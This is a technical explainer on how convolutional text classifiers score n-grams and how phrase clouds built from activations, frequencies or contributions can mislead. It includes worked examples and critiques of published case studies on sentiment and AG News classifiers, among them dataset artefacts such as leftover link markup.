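# Explaining convolutional text classifiers by their most-weighted phrases: what phrase clouds show and where they mislead

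## How a convolutional text classifier scores phrases, and how phrase clouds are made

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as Sports or Business for a news item, or positive or negative for a product review. A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that does this by sliding small sets of learned weights over the text and scoring every short run of words. "Convolutional" refers to this sliding, which applies the same weights at every position. A run of n consecutive words is called an n-gram, or a bigram for two words and a trigram for three.

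People can read the phrases being scored, so researchers often explain such a classifier by listing its highest-scoring phrases. Many draw the list as a phrase cloud, a word cloud of n-grams in which a larger font marks a higher score or a more frequent phrase. Whether the largest phrases explain the classifier's decisions depends on what the font size measures and how the network later uses the scores.

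Large language models now set the standard for accuracy in text classification. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve methods, none of them a convolutional network, on 22 datasets, and a large language model scored highest on 21. Convolutional classifiers are still used as small components, as in *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), which uses one to screen the machine-written rationales on which it trains a large language model for cybersecurity.

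### From words to class scores

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, describe the common form of the network. It first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of d numbers in which words used in similar ways get similar values. Jacovi and colleagues use d = 50 and start from GloVe, a public set of word vectors, which are then adjusted during training. For an n-gram of ℓ words that begins at position i, the network joins the ℓ word vectors end to end into one long vector, u_i.

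A filter, also called a kernel, is a vector f_j of learned weights, exactly as long as u_i. A bigram filter over 50-number word vectors therefore holds 100 weights. The score that filter j gives to the n-gram at position i is its activation:

F_ij = u_i · f_j

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. Similar words have similar vectors, so a filter that gives "had no issues" a high activation will tend to do the same for "had no problems". Many implementations add the same constant, called the bias, to all of a filter's activations, which doesn't affect which n-gram has the highest activation.

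A longer text yields more activations, but the last layer needs a fixed number of inputs. Global max-pooling solves this by keeping only the highest activation of each filter over the whole text. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

The n-gram whose activation survives is the selected n-gram for that filter. This step discards a lot of information. The networks in *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) take texts of 150 words and have ten filters each for bigrams, trigrams and four-word phrases. Such a text contains 444 of these n-grams and produces 4,440 activations, of which 30 survive. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an n-gram that no filter selects does not influence the decision, and that the last layer receives only the surviving numbers, not the phrases behind them. Position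 and repetition are also lost, so ten occurrences of "not great" in a review leave the same pooled value as one.

The last layer is linear. It multiplies the pooled values by a table of output weights W, with one row for each class and one column for each filter, and a function called softmax converts the results into probabilities:

o = softmax(Wp)

The score of class k is the sum of W_kj × p_j over all filters j, usually plus a constant for the class. Each term is one filter's contribution to that class score. Softmax raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

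### A small example

An invented classifier has two classes, Business and Science/Technology, and two bigram filters, A and B. Its input is "the company unveiled new software", which contains four bigrams. The activations might be as follows.

| Bigram | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| the company | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| company unveiled | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| unveiled new | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| new software | 0.3 | 2.0 |

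Filter A selects "the company" at 4.0 and Filter B selects "new software" at 2.0. Let the output weights of A be 0.1 for Business and 0.1 for Science/Technology, and those of B be −0.5 and 1.0. Then:

Business: 4.0 × 0.1 + 2.0 × (−0.5) = 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6

Science/Technology: 4.0 × 0.1 + 2.0 × 1.0 = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4

Softmax gives Science/Technology a probability of 0.95. Switching Filter A off changes the scores to −1.0 and 2.0, but the gap between them is still 3.0, so the probability stays at 0.95. Switching Filter B off instead gives both classes a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.5. "The company" has twice the activation of "new software" but does not help separate the classes.

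Leaving the class constants aside, the log-odds of class k against class m are the sum over filters of p_j × (W_kj − W_mj). Each filter contributes its pooled value times the difference between its output weights for the two classes, so its effect on the choice depends on those weights as well as on its activation.

### What the font size can stand for

A phrase cloud may size each phrase by its activation, by how often the classifier selects it, or by its contribution. In the example, an activation cloud prints "the company" at twice the size of "new software".

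A frequency cloud sizes each phrase by how often the filters select it across a collection of texts. Suppose that "the company" appears in 300 of 1,000 Science/Technology articles and "new software" in 10, and that the two filters select these phrases wherever they occur. The cloud then prints "the company" thirty times as large. The count depends both on how high a phrase scores against the others in each text and on how common the phrase is, because common phrases have many more chances to be selected.

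A phrase's contribution to a class also takes the output weights into account. For Science/Technology, "new software" contributes 2.0 and "the company" 0.4, which is a more sensible order. But for Business, "the company" contributes 0.4 and "new software" −1.0, so a Business cloud ranked by contribution puts "the company" on top, even though it contributes just as much to Science/Technology. Subtracting the phrase's contribution to the other class, or its average contribution to all classes when there are more than two, corrects this. "The company" then scores zero in both clouds.

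Activation also has an arbitrary scale, which matters when a cloud mixes phrases from several filters. If we multiply all the weights of Filter B by ten and divide its output weights by ten, the class scores and predictions stay the same for every text. But "new software" now has an activation of 20.0 and appears much larger than "the company" in the cloud. Two classifiers that behave identically can thus produce opposite activation clouds, although their contribution clouds are the same. Within a single filter, activations are comparable because all n-grams pass through the same output weights, so a higher positive activation does mean a larger effect.

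These quantities are easy to confuse. *Text classification with pixel embedding* (Liu, Yin and Du, 2019) states that a larger activation shows that a filter detects the bigram more frequently, and later that it shows the bigram is more relevant for the classification. Neither claim follows from the formula. An activation is a dot product for one occurrence of one phrase, so it doesn't measure frequency, and it is computed before the layers that determine how much the phrase contributes to each class's score.

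### Three ways to make the list

The most common recipe produces one list or cloud for each filter. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues follow it in this form:

1. Run the training texts through the trained network.
2. For each filter, record the n-gram that max-pooling selects in each text, with its activation.
3. Draw the recorded n-grams in one cloud, with font size proportional to activation.
4. Look up the filter's output weights to see which class it supports.

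A cloud in their paper shows bigrams such as "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Other researchers list the few n-grams with the highest activations instead of drawing a cloud. In a network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews, the top trigram for one filter is "poorly designed junk", with an activation of 7.31, and the top trigram for another is "still working perfect", with 6.42.

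The fourth step connects the phrases to a class. Jacovi and colleagues assign each filter to the class for which its output weight is largest, even if the difference is tiny. If Filter A had weights of 0.10 and 0.11, it would count as a Science/Technology filter but do almost nothing to separate the two classes. It seems better to print the weights themselves, which show which class a filter favors and by how much. For example, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report a filter from a classifier of restaurant reviews with weights of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative.

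A second recipe yields one cloud for each class. Liu and colleagues apply it to AG News, a standard collection of short news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science & Technology), with 1,900 test items in each. Their network is unusual in that it takes a picture of each printed word in place of a word vector, but its filters still cover whole words and score n-grams. The steps are:

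1. Run the test items of one class through the network.
2. Note which bigrams the filters detect in each item.
3. Count how often each bigram turns up.
4. Draw the bigrams with font size according to the count, and repeat for the other classes.

The paper does not define when a bigram counts as detected, but presumably it must have the highest activation in the text or in a stretch of it. More importantly, the method does not use the output weights. A phrase enters the Business cloud because it occurs in Business items and some filter responds to it, regardless of what the later layers do with that response. If the example text is labeled Science/Technology, it adds one count each for "the company" and "new software" to the Science/Technology cloud.

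To rank n-grams by contribution one has to go through the last layer. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, describe the procedure for a single text:

1. Take the activations of each n-gram under all filters.
2. Keep those that survived max-pooling and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply what remains by the output weights, which gives the n-gram a share of every class score.
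4. Rank the n-grams by their share of the class in question.

The shares and the constants add up to the class scores, so the list, together with the constants, fully accounts for the last layer's sum. If several filters select the same n-gram, it gets a share from each. Cheng and colleagues also divide each activation among the words of the n-gram, in proportion to what each word added to the dot product.

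Turning these single-text lists into a cloud for a whole class also requires choosing how to combine the shares, and authors would do well to state their choice. Summing the shares over all texts favors frequent phrases, so a phrase with a tiny effect in thousands of texts can outrank one that is decisive in fifty. Averaging over only the texts in which the phrase occurs avoids this, but gives a lot of space in the cloud to phrases that occur only once or twice.

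### Saliency and faithfulness

Strictly, saliency maps come from attribution methods, which divide one prediction among the parts of the input, but people sometimes call phrase clouds saliency maps too. The name comes from images that mark the pixels on which a vision model's output depends. Gradient methods calculate how much a class score would change if a word vector changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and passes it back layer by layer until every word has a share. LIME hides words from the text, records the resulting predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them, all without access to the network's weights.

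An activation list reports a value from the middle of the network and ignores the output weights, while attribution covers the whole route from words to class score. The gradients of the Science/Technology score with respect to the pooled values of Filter B and Filter A are their output weights, 1.0 and 0.1. Propagating the gradient back to the word vectors and multiplying it by those vectors gives 2.0 for "new software", which is the phrase's contribution. Gradient-times-input and the contribution recipe therefore agree exactly on a network with one convolutional layer, a linear output and no filter biases. This agreement does not hold for deeper networks.

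Where an attribution method starts matters as much as which method is used. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues start LRP at the value of a single filter rather than at a class score, because they want to explain what the filter responds to. In a convolutional network, this leads back to the selected n-gram, and they note that the resulting cloud is the same as the one from max-pooling. A cloud made with an attribution method therefore does not necessarily explain the classifier's predictions.

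An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, however convincing it looks. In the example, "the company" looks like a good reason for filing an article under Business, but it is not a reason for the classifier's decision. A scrap of leftover web markup looks absurd in a cloud but may be what the classifier relies on. Phrase clouds are post-hoc explanations, meaning that someone constructs them after training for a model that does not supply its own. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that post-hoc methods often struggle to capture how the model turns inputs into predictions.

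Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what it is claimed to explain. The activation cloud in the example accurately records what the two filters did, but it is unfaithful if presented as the reason the article was classified as Science/Technology. Even contributions, which do account for the class scores, don't predict how those scores will change when the text is edited. If "new software" is deleted, Filter B's highest-scoring bigram becomes "company unveiled", at 0.4. The class scores become 0.2 and 0.8, which gives Science/Technology a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.5 if the filter were switched off altogether. Deletion tests, which many researchers use to check explanations, measure this combined effect of removing one phrase and having the filter select another.

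### The whole model or one prediction

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Model interpretability means giving a structured account of what a trained model has learned, while prediction interpretability means explaining how the model reached its output for one text. In a network with a linear last layer, this distinction appears in the formula Wp, because the output weights W are the same for every text and the pooled values p change with each one.

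Clouds for single filters are model-level explanations. They suggest what sort of phrase a filter responds to across a collection, but they can't show which phrases determined how a given article was classified, since a cloud's top phrases may not occur in that article. Max-pooling also selects an n-gram in every text, including texts that contain nothing like the filter's usual phrases. Jacovi and colleagues call such selections accidental and use a threshold for each filter to remove them. A prediction-level list that skips this step can be full of accidental selections.

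A contribution list for one text has the opposite limitation, since it explains that text but gives little information about how the classifier treats others. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues chose to explain the whole model because they want people to repair classifiers by disabling bad filters. They argue that corrections to individual predictions can add up to worse overall performance and cannot fix faults that the available examples do not reveal.

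The per-class cloud pools phrases selected from many texts, so it looks like a summary of many decisions, but no step in making it tests what decided any of them. A phrase that filters selected in 600 articles will dominate the cloud even if it decided the classification of none, while one that decided the classification of three articles out of 1,900 will be invisible.

### When more layers follow the pooling

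The explanation so far of contributions and of a filter's class assumes that only a linear layer follows the pooling. Some classifiers have further layers there, separated by a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Jacovi and colleagues remark in a footnote that this makes it significantly harder to say how each feature contributes to each class. A second invented example shows why.

Keep the pooled values p_A and p_B, and insert two hidden units:

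h_1 = ReLU(p_A − 3p_B), which counts towards Business with weight 1

h_2 = ReLU(p_A + 3p_B − 6), which counts towards Science/Technology with weight 1

In a text where Filter A activates at 4.0 on "the company" and Filter B does not activate, p_A = 4 and p_B = 0. This gives h_1 = 4 and h_2 = 0, and the text goes to Business. Any increase in p_A raises the Business score by the same amount. In the earlier text, p_A = 4 and p_B = 2, which gives h_1 = 0 and h_2 = 4. That text goes to Science/Technology, and any increase in p_A raises the Science/Technology score. So the same filter, with the same phrase and activation, pushes towards Business in one text and Science/Technology in the other. Filter A has no column of output weights that shows its class, because its effective weight depends on which hidden units are active, and that depends on the rest of the text.

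Dividing the score among the phrases is also no longer simple arithmetic. In the second text, setting either p_A or p_B alone to zero lowers the Science/Technology score from 4 to 0, so by this test each phrase is responsible for the whole score. Any split into shares needs a convention for handling this overlap. Attribution methods use different conventions, which is one reason they can disagree about the same prediction.

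The network that Liu and colleagues built for AG News has three fully connected layers after the pooling, which reduce 1,250 values to 512, then to 100, then to one score for each class. They do not state whether nonlinear functions separate these layers. If none do, the three layers are equivalent to a single linear layer, but each filter still has more than one weight for each class. This is because Liu and colleagues pool over short stretches of the text instead of all of it, so each of their 50 filters produces 25 values, and each value has its own weights. A phrase near the start of an article could then count for Business and the same phrase near the end for Science & Technology. If ReLUs do separate the layers, as is usual, a phrase's effect also depends on the rest of the text. In either case, a large phrase in one of their clouds shows that filters responded to it in articles of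 that class, but finding which way it moved the decision requires checking each article.

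## Case reports: what researchers have read from lists of top phrases

Several claims about what convolutional text classifiers learn rest on evidence similar to a medical case report, which describes one or a few patients closely without measuring how common their condition is. A researcher trains one network, prints some of its top phrases and describes the pattern in them. How much a reader can conclude depends largely on how the researcher chose the phrases.

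### Sentiment and negation in film reviews

In *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) trained a network on 6,920 sentences from film reviews to classify sentences as positive or negative. It classified 86.8% of the test sentences correctly. Its first layer has 288 filters, each seven words wide, which they call feature detectors.

These filters are much simpler than the ones described so far. The network represents each word by 48 numbers, but a filter reads only one of them, and there are six filters for each number (6 × 48 = 288). The activation of a filter on a run of seven words is therefore

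F = m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + … + m_7x_7

where x_t is the number that the filter reads for the t-th word and m_t is its weight for that position. The network learns its word vectors from scratch, so one of the 48 numbers could turn into something like a scale from bad words to good ones. A filter that reads this number with positive weights would then score highest on runs of words packed with praise.

For each filter, Kalchbrenner and colleagues ranked all the 7-grams in their validation and test sentences by activation. They printed the top five for four filters, which they labelled positive, negative, "not" and "too". The positive list includes "lovely comedic moments and several fine performances". They also mentioned filters for "all", "or", "with...that" and "as...as", but printed no phrases for them. They concluded that the filters learn particular n-grams as well as patterns within n-grams,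 including grammatical ones.

The "not" and "too" lists are good evidence of what their filters respond to. All five phrases in the "not" list begin with "not", "no" or "n't", and the five phrases in the "too" list contain "too" ten times in total. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, given that there were thousands of 7-grams to choose from. But the "not" list includes both praise ("n't stop me from enjoying much of") and criticism ("n't have any huge laughs in its"). The filter seems to detect that something is negated, while the later layers have to identify what is negated.

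The negative list fits its label less well. Four of its phrases criticise a film, such as "it fails the most basic test as", but the fifth, "hood rats butt their ugly heads in", describes what some characters do. Perhaps the filter responds to "ugly", or to "rats". Another phrase, ", too dull and pretentious to be", is also in the "too" list. It suits both labels, so it doesn't show whether a filter responds to "too" or to "dull". Since the activation is a sum with one term for each word, printing the seven terms for each phrase would have shown which words the filter responded to.

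The labels "positive" and "negative" describe the phrases, and the filters don't necessarily push the decision in the same direction. Kalchbrenner and colleagues report no weights that connect these filters to the two classes, and no single weight could describe a filter's effect, because several steps separate it from the decision. The network adds each filter's activations to those of a neighbouring filter, keeps the highest sums (about one for every two words in the sentence), and passes them through a nonlinear function to another layer of filters. The network can therefore discard a 7-gram at the top of one filter's list because the neighbouring filter gives it a low score.

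### Phrases that were absent from the training data

Johnson and Zhang (2015), in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used output weights to choose which phrases to print. Their network classifies Amazon reviews of electronics as positive or negative, and was trained on 25,000 reviews and tested on another 25,000. It has 1,000 trigram filters, global max-pooling and a single layer on top that assigns a weight to each filter.

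For each class, the researchers took the five filters with the highest output weights and printed two or three training trigrams that strongly activate each one. The top negative filter responds to "completely useless ." and "return policy .", and the top positive filter to "works perfectly !" and "love this product". It makes sense that "return policy ." appears with "completely useless ." because buyers who mention a return policy are probably unhappy, even though the policy is not a fault in the product.

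Choosing filters this way ties the phrases to a class. But a filter's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output weight, so ranking by either one alone is incomplete. A filter with a large output weight can still matter in few reviews if it seldom activates strongly. Johnson and Zhang don't report how often their ten filters made a difference.

They also printed 19 trigrams from the test reviews that never occur in the training reviews, and neither do the bigrams inside them. The trigrams include "am entirely satisfied", "was hugely disappointed" and "best hub ever", and all 19 strongly activate filters with large output weights.

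Each filter has a separate weight for each of the 30,000 most frequent words in each of the three positions, instead of using ready-made word vectors. The activation of a trigram is the sum of its three weights plus a constant. Suppose that "am very satisfied" and "am so satisfied" appear in many positive training reviews. A filter might then learn a weight of 0.5 for "am" in first position and 1.0 for "satisfied" in third (the numbers are invented). If "entirely" has a weight near zero in second position, "am entirely satisfied" gets about 1.5, even if the phrase never appeared in training. "Not" occurs often enough in second position to acquire a strongly negative weight, say −2.0, which lowers "am not satisfied" to −0.5.

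One of the 19 trigrams is "am incredicbly satisfied". The misspelled word is presumably not among the 30,000, in which case the network represents it as a row of zeros and its response to the trigram depends only on the other two words.

The list shows that the filters can generalise to new phrases. A classifier with one weight for each whole n-gram has no weight for a trigram that was not in its training data, and has to rely on the single words. The list doesn't show how often this matters. Johnson and Zhang write that there are many more such trigrams and that they list only a small portion, chosen to fit certain patterns, but they give no count. Error rates give a rough idea of the scale. The network misclassified 7.64% of the test reviews, while a standard linear classifier given single words, bigrams and trigrams misclassified 8.71%, a difference of about 270 reviews. Another n-gram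 method reached 8.11%, which narrows the gap to about 120. Generalisation to new trigrams may explain part of this gap, but the methods also differ in other ways.

A high activation also doesn't guarantee that a trigram affected the classification of its review. Max-pooling discards "am entirely satisfied" if any other trigram in the review scores higher under the same filter. Johnson and Zhang describe the 19 trigrams as contributing to predictions, but they don't state whether max-pooling kept each one.

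The same arithmetic can also produce errors. If the training reviews contain few phrases like "am barely satisfied", the weight of "barely" in second position will be near zero, like the weight of "entirely", and the filter will score the phrase as praise. A list of only successful patterns leaves out such cases, so readers can't use it to judge how reliable the generalisation is.

### Phrase clouds for four kinds of news

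Liu and colleagues drew their clouds from a whole test set instead of a few filters. Their network turns each word into a picture of 20 by 131 pixels, which is wide enough for 17 letters, and they remove longer words. It stacks the pictures like the frames of a film. A filter covers the whole pictures of neighbouring words, multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. This is the usual dot product, but it captures visual similarity. The picture of "sport" is nearly the same as that of "spurt" but not that of "football".

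The network has 50 such filters. It classified 87% of the AG News test items correctly, compared with 84% to 86% for the four other methods in the comparison. TensorFlow, whose catalogue describes the dataset, lists 30,000 training items for each of the four classes. The clouds come from the 7,600 test items, and font size shows how often the filters detected a bigram. These are the main phrases:

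| Class | Prominent bigrams |
|---|---|
| World | in Iraq (the most frequent), Canadian Press, NEW YORK, President Bush, UNITED NATIONS |
| Sports | World Cup, the Olympic, Formula One |
| Business | the company, target= stocks, Oil prices |
| Science & Technology | the company, Apple Company, NEW YORK |

Liu and colleagues call their model much more interpretable than existing methods. They use phrases that appear in two classes' clouds to explain why the network confuses those classes. Most of the phrases suit their classes, but several steps in the reasoning are doubtful.

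It isn't clear which network the clouds describe. The filters in the paper's settings are three words wide, but the clouds contain two-word phrases. Liu and colleagues say they study bigrams because these are convenient to visualise, so they may have trained a second network with two-word filters. They don't state which version reached 87%.

Their explanation of why activations differ is also weak. They reason that the filters detect frequent n-grams repeatedly during training, so these n-grams end up with larger activations. But a given filter's dot product for "Oil prices" is the same whether the phrase occurs once or a thousand times, so frequency can only have an effect by changing the filter's weights during training. Training changes the weights to reduce classification errors. A phrase that is common in Business items and rare elsewhere will keep pushing the weights in the same direction,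 and its activation may well grow. A phrase that is equally common in all four classes, as "in the" might be, has no such consistent effect. A rare phrase can also have a high activation because it resembles a phrase that matters. The paper doesn't include a plot of activation against frequency, which would have tested the claim.

The font size depends on what counts as detecting a bigram, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose a bigram is detected if it survives pooling over its stretch of text. If the stretches are three bigrams long and don't overlap, a bigram only has to outscore the other two in its stretch. Each filter then keeps a third of all the bigrams, and with 50 filters, almost every bigram would survive in at least one. The cloud would be close to a plain count of bigrams, and phrases like "of the" would probably fill it.

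Since "in Iraq" is the largest phrase for World, Liu and colleagues probably used a stricter rule. They describe finding an item's most relevant bigram by taking the highest activation across all filters and positions. If they counted only these bigrams, each item added one to the cloud for its class. The clouds would then depend heavily on which filters produce large numbers, which is arbitrary, and they would reflect only one activation per item, although the later layers receive 1,250 values for each. Under either rule, a plain bigram count for each class, printed next to the clouds, would have shown how much the network added.

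The pooling settings include a "dilation" of 3. In PyTorch, a programming library whose layer names match those in the paper, this makes the pooling layer compare every third value instead of adjacent ones. Because the layer also moves forward three places at a time, it would read only every third n-gram, and the other two-thirds could not affect the classification. Liu and colleagues state that the stretches they pool don't overlap, which would be untrue with this setting, so the 3 may be a misprint. If it is correct, the clouds may include many occurrences of phrases that never reached the later layers.

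Even a phrase that gets through could have counted for or against its class, because the three fully connected layers after the pooling keep any filter from being tied to one class.

### "target= stocks" and other leftovers

Liu and colleagues list "target= stocks" among the Business phrases without comment. The phrase comes from web link code in the AG News texts, which is visible in *ray summit classy*, a copy of those texts on Hugging Face. In a Reuters item about Nortel, the code for a link to its share price follows the company's name and includes the string "target=/stocks/quickinfo/fullquote". Items about General Electric and Vivendi contain the same string.

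If we replace the slashes with spaces, the string begins with "target= stocks". Liu and colleagues must have split it in this or a similar way, because they remove words longer than 17 letters and the unbroken string has 34 characters. They say an advantage of their method is that users don't have to remove noise from the text first, which would explain why the code was still there.

The phrase is therefore an artefact, a token associated with a class in the data for reasons unrelated to the task. In these items the link accompanies the name of a company with traded shares, so it is a useful clue to business news in this dataset, but it would not help classify articles from a publisher that formats its links differently. We can't use the copy to determine how often the string occurs in each class, because its labels seem unreliable. The Vivendi item, for example, is about a fine for misleading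 investors but is labelled Sports.

Copies with more plausible labels contain other leftovers. In Hugging Face's *ag news*, "Quote, Profile, Research", apparently from another kind of share-price link, appears in a Business item about United Parcel Service and in a Science & Technology item about Microsoft. The share-price leftovers seem to be associated with companies more than with the Business class. Another sample on Hugging Face has a fragment of a web script in a Business item and font codes in a Science & Technology item.

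Some of the World phrases are probably artefacts too, though they are harder to recognise. "Canadian Press" is a news agency. In the copy with the Nortel item, its name appears twice in a story about Tony Blair and twice in one about Darfur peace talks, neither of which concerns Canada. "NEW YORK" is typically a dateline, the place name that opens an agency report. It opens a World item on the death of the baseball player Ken Caminiti and a Business item on housing. Since the network works with pictures, it treats "NEW YORK" and "New York" as different phrases, so the capitalised phrase in the cloud mostly comes from datelines. "UNITED NATIONS" is presumably a dateline as well. If so, three of the five phrases listed for World reflect how news agencies format their reports.

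Phrase clouds are good for finding artefacts like these, since this doesn't require the cloud to explain any decision. Anyone who notices "target= stocks" can search the data, find the link code and delete it. This takes little effort and is worth doing even if the classifier hardly used the code. Showing that the classifier relied on the code would require removing it from the test items and checking whether the predictions change, which Liu and colleagues did not do. The method also depends on the reader recognising the artefact. Liu and colleagues describe "Canadian Press" as a phrase associated with World news, which is true of the dataset, but they miss the reason.

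### How typical the printed examples are

Kalchbrenner and colleagues printed phrases for 4 of their 288 filters, or 1.4%, and Johnson and Zhang for 10 of 1,000. Neither paper explains how its authors chose among the phrases or filters that met their criteria. Authors tend to prefer clear examples, and four clear filters would be easy to find even in a network where most filters respond to a mixture of unrelated phrases.

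In *Learning Semantically Coherent and Reusable Kernels in Convolution Neural Nets*, Lakshmana, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2016) had the opposite incentive, because they wanted to show that ordinary filters are hard to interpret and that their own are better. They trained a standard network on sentences from film reviews, with 100 filters each for three-, four- and five-word phrases. The top phrases they print for one five-word filter include "simply the best family film" and "as the worst and only". They conclude that such filters are not semantically coherent, that is, a filter's top phrases don't share a meaning.

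The word vectors may be part of the reason. This network uses fixed vectors from a large collection of news text, in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, even if they are opposites. Lakshmana and colleagues got poor groups for this reason when they grouped phrases by their vectors. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "good" and "bad" score 0.71 and "best" and "worst" score 0.58. A filter that responds to one word of such a pair will thus tend to respond to the other. Kalchbrenner and colleagues' network learned its vectors from the sentiment labels, so it could move opposites apart. Both papers may therefore be right about their own networks, but their results may not hold for a network with different word vectors.

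Lakshmana and colleagues also measured all 300 filters, which gives much stronger evidence of what is typical than a list does. They gave each filter a coherence score based on how close its top 50 phrases are to one another, using the word vectors and a dictionary of positive and negative words. Only 7% of the ordinary filters scored above 0.6, compared with 48% of the filters they built from groups of similar phrases. The comparison favours their own filters, because they formed the groups with the same measure of distance.

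The 7% probably also understates how many ordinary filters have a recognisable pattern, because the score measures how alike whole phrases are and misses filters that respond consistently to one word, whatever the others are. The "not" filter in the film-review network has an obvious pattern, but it might well score low, since phrases such as "n't stop me from enjoying much of" and "no movement , no , not much" have little in common besides negation.

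Printing filters drawn at random would be a simple improvement. If twenty random filters from a network all show a clear pattern, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of its filters do, because with a smaller share the chance of twenty successes would be below 5%. Hand-picked examples don't allow such an estimate, however many there are, because four clear filters picked from 288 show only that at least four of the 288 are clear.

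Random sampling would still not show that the network's decisions depend on these patterns. A network could contain a perfect detector for "too" whose signal the later layers cancel out, and the detector's top phrases would be the same as if those layers used the signal.

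## What a phrase shared between two classes shows

Liu and colleagues use phrases shared by pairs of their AG News clouds to explain the network's errors. "NEW YORK" is prominent for World and for Science & Technology, so they suspect that the filters are ambiguous between these classes. "The company" is prominent for Business and for Science & Technology, and they write that it clearly belongs to both. The Sports cloud shares no prominent phrase with the other three, so they consider Sports the most distinctive class. They support this with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many items of each true class the network assigned to each class. Sports has the highest share of correct classifications.

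The more two classes overlap in the phrases the filters select, the more often the network seems likely to confuse them, because its later layers receive only the pooled activations. If the filters produced exactly the same range of values for Business and for Science & Technology, no later layer could separate the two classes. But one shared phrase among hundreds is far from complete overlap, and showing that it makes confusion more likely would take evidence.

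### Checking all six pairs

The result for Sports concerns one class, but the argument is about pairs of classes. Four classes form six pairs, and the network should most often confuse the classes in the two pairs that share a phrase. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the pairs individually.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a different classifier, based on the pre-trained language model BERT. This classifier got 93.75% of the same 7,600 test items right and made 475 errors. The paper groups items whose results depended on similar training examples. Nine of the groups consist almost entirely of errors and together contain 438 of the 475. The percentages in the paper seem to be shares of these 438 errors. For example, it gives 10.3% for Business items classified as World, and one group consists of 45 such items, which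 is 10.3% of 438.

| Pair of classes | Shared phrase in the clouds | Share of BERT's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Science & Technology | the company | 55% |
| Business and World | none named | 19.7% |
| World and Science & Technology | NEW YORK | 15.8% |
| Business and Sports | none | at least 4.1% |
| Science & Technology and Sports | none | at least 2.7% |
| World and Sports | none | at most 2.7% |

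The two pairs with a shared phrase rank first and third. Business and World rank second, although Liu and colleagues name no phrase that their clouds share. The match is fairly good, but six pairs can't provide much evidence. Of the 15 ways to pick two pairs from six, 2 match at least this well, so a random pick would do so about 13% of the time.

BERT is also a poor substitute for the network that produced the clouds. That network was 87% accurate and made about 990 errors, so at least half of them were on items that BERT classified correctly. Still, other classifiers show a similar pattern. The model in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) most often confused Business with Science & Technology. *NatCat* (2020) reports that a group of models related to BERT often misclassified both Science & Technology and World items as Business.

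Such different models confuse the same classes, which weakens the argument from the clouds. BERT has no n-gram filters of this kind, so the confusion probably comes from the articles. The instructions for judges in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) state that AG News topics frequently overlap, and give a technology company's earnings as an example. Articles on such subjects would produce both shared phrases and errors, so the two could occur together even if the phrases caused none of the errors.

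### Frequent phrases and informative phrases

An invented example shows why a large shared phrase may have little effect. Suppose that Business and Science & Technology have 1,900 texts each, and that two phrases occur in the following numbers of texts:

| Phrase | Business | Science & Technology | Odds in favour of Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| the company | 300 | 200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| oil prices | 60 | 1 | 60 to 1 |

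In a Business cloud sized by frequency, "the company" is five times as large as "oil prices", but it is much weaker evidence that a text belongs to the class. If we know only that a text contains "the company", the probability that it is a Business text is 300/500, or 60%. For "oil prices", the probability is 60/61, or 98%.

A text may contain both phrases. Bayes' rule gives the odds by multiplying the odds before seeing any phrase by the odds for each phrase, provided the phrases are independent within each class. The starting odds are even because the classes are the same size, as they are in AG News, where *ISBC* (2026) counts 31,900 texts in each class across the training and test data. The result is

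1 × 1.5 × 60 = 90 to 1 in favour of Business.

Independence means that a Business text with "oil prices" is no more likely than other Business texts to contain "the company", and likewise for Science & Technology. This assumption may be false. If every text with "oil prices" also contained "the company", the second phrase would leave the odds at 60 to 1. Either way, the text is almost certainly about business, and the shared phrase does not harm the classification.

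"The company" is a problem only in texts that contain little other evidence. If it were the only useful phrase in all 500 texts where it occurs, the best rule would be to classify them all as Business, which would be wrong for 200 of them.

A phrase that is equally common in both classes has odds of 1 to 1, so the classification depends on the other phrases. A phrase generally has to favour the wrong class to push a text into it, so the phrases most likely to cause errors are those distinctive of one class that appear in texts from the other. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* gives an example. An expert who examined Business items close to the boundary with Science & Technology found one that mentioned "google" twice. The model associated "google" with technology from its first layers onwards, and the word was important in how the model processed the item.

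### Overlap and confusion can occur separately

Two classes may or may not share a prominent phrase, and a classifier may or may not confuse them often. All four combinations are possible:

| | Often confused | Rarely confused |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent shared phrase** | The texts contain little else that separates the classes | Other phrases decide most texts |
| **No prominent shared phrase** | Many different phrases, each too rare for the cloud, favour the wrong class | Each class has its own vocabulary |

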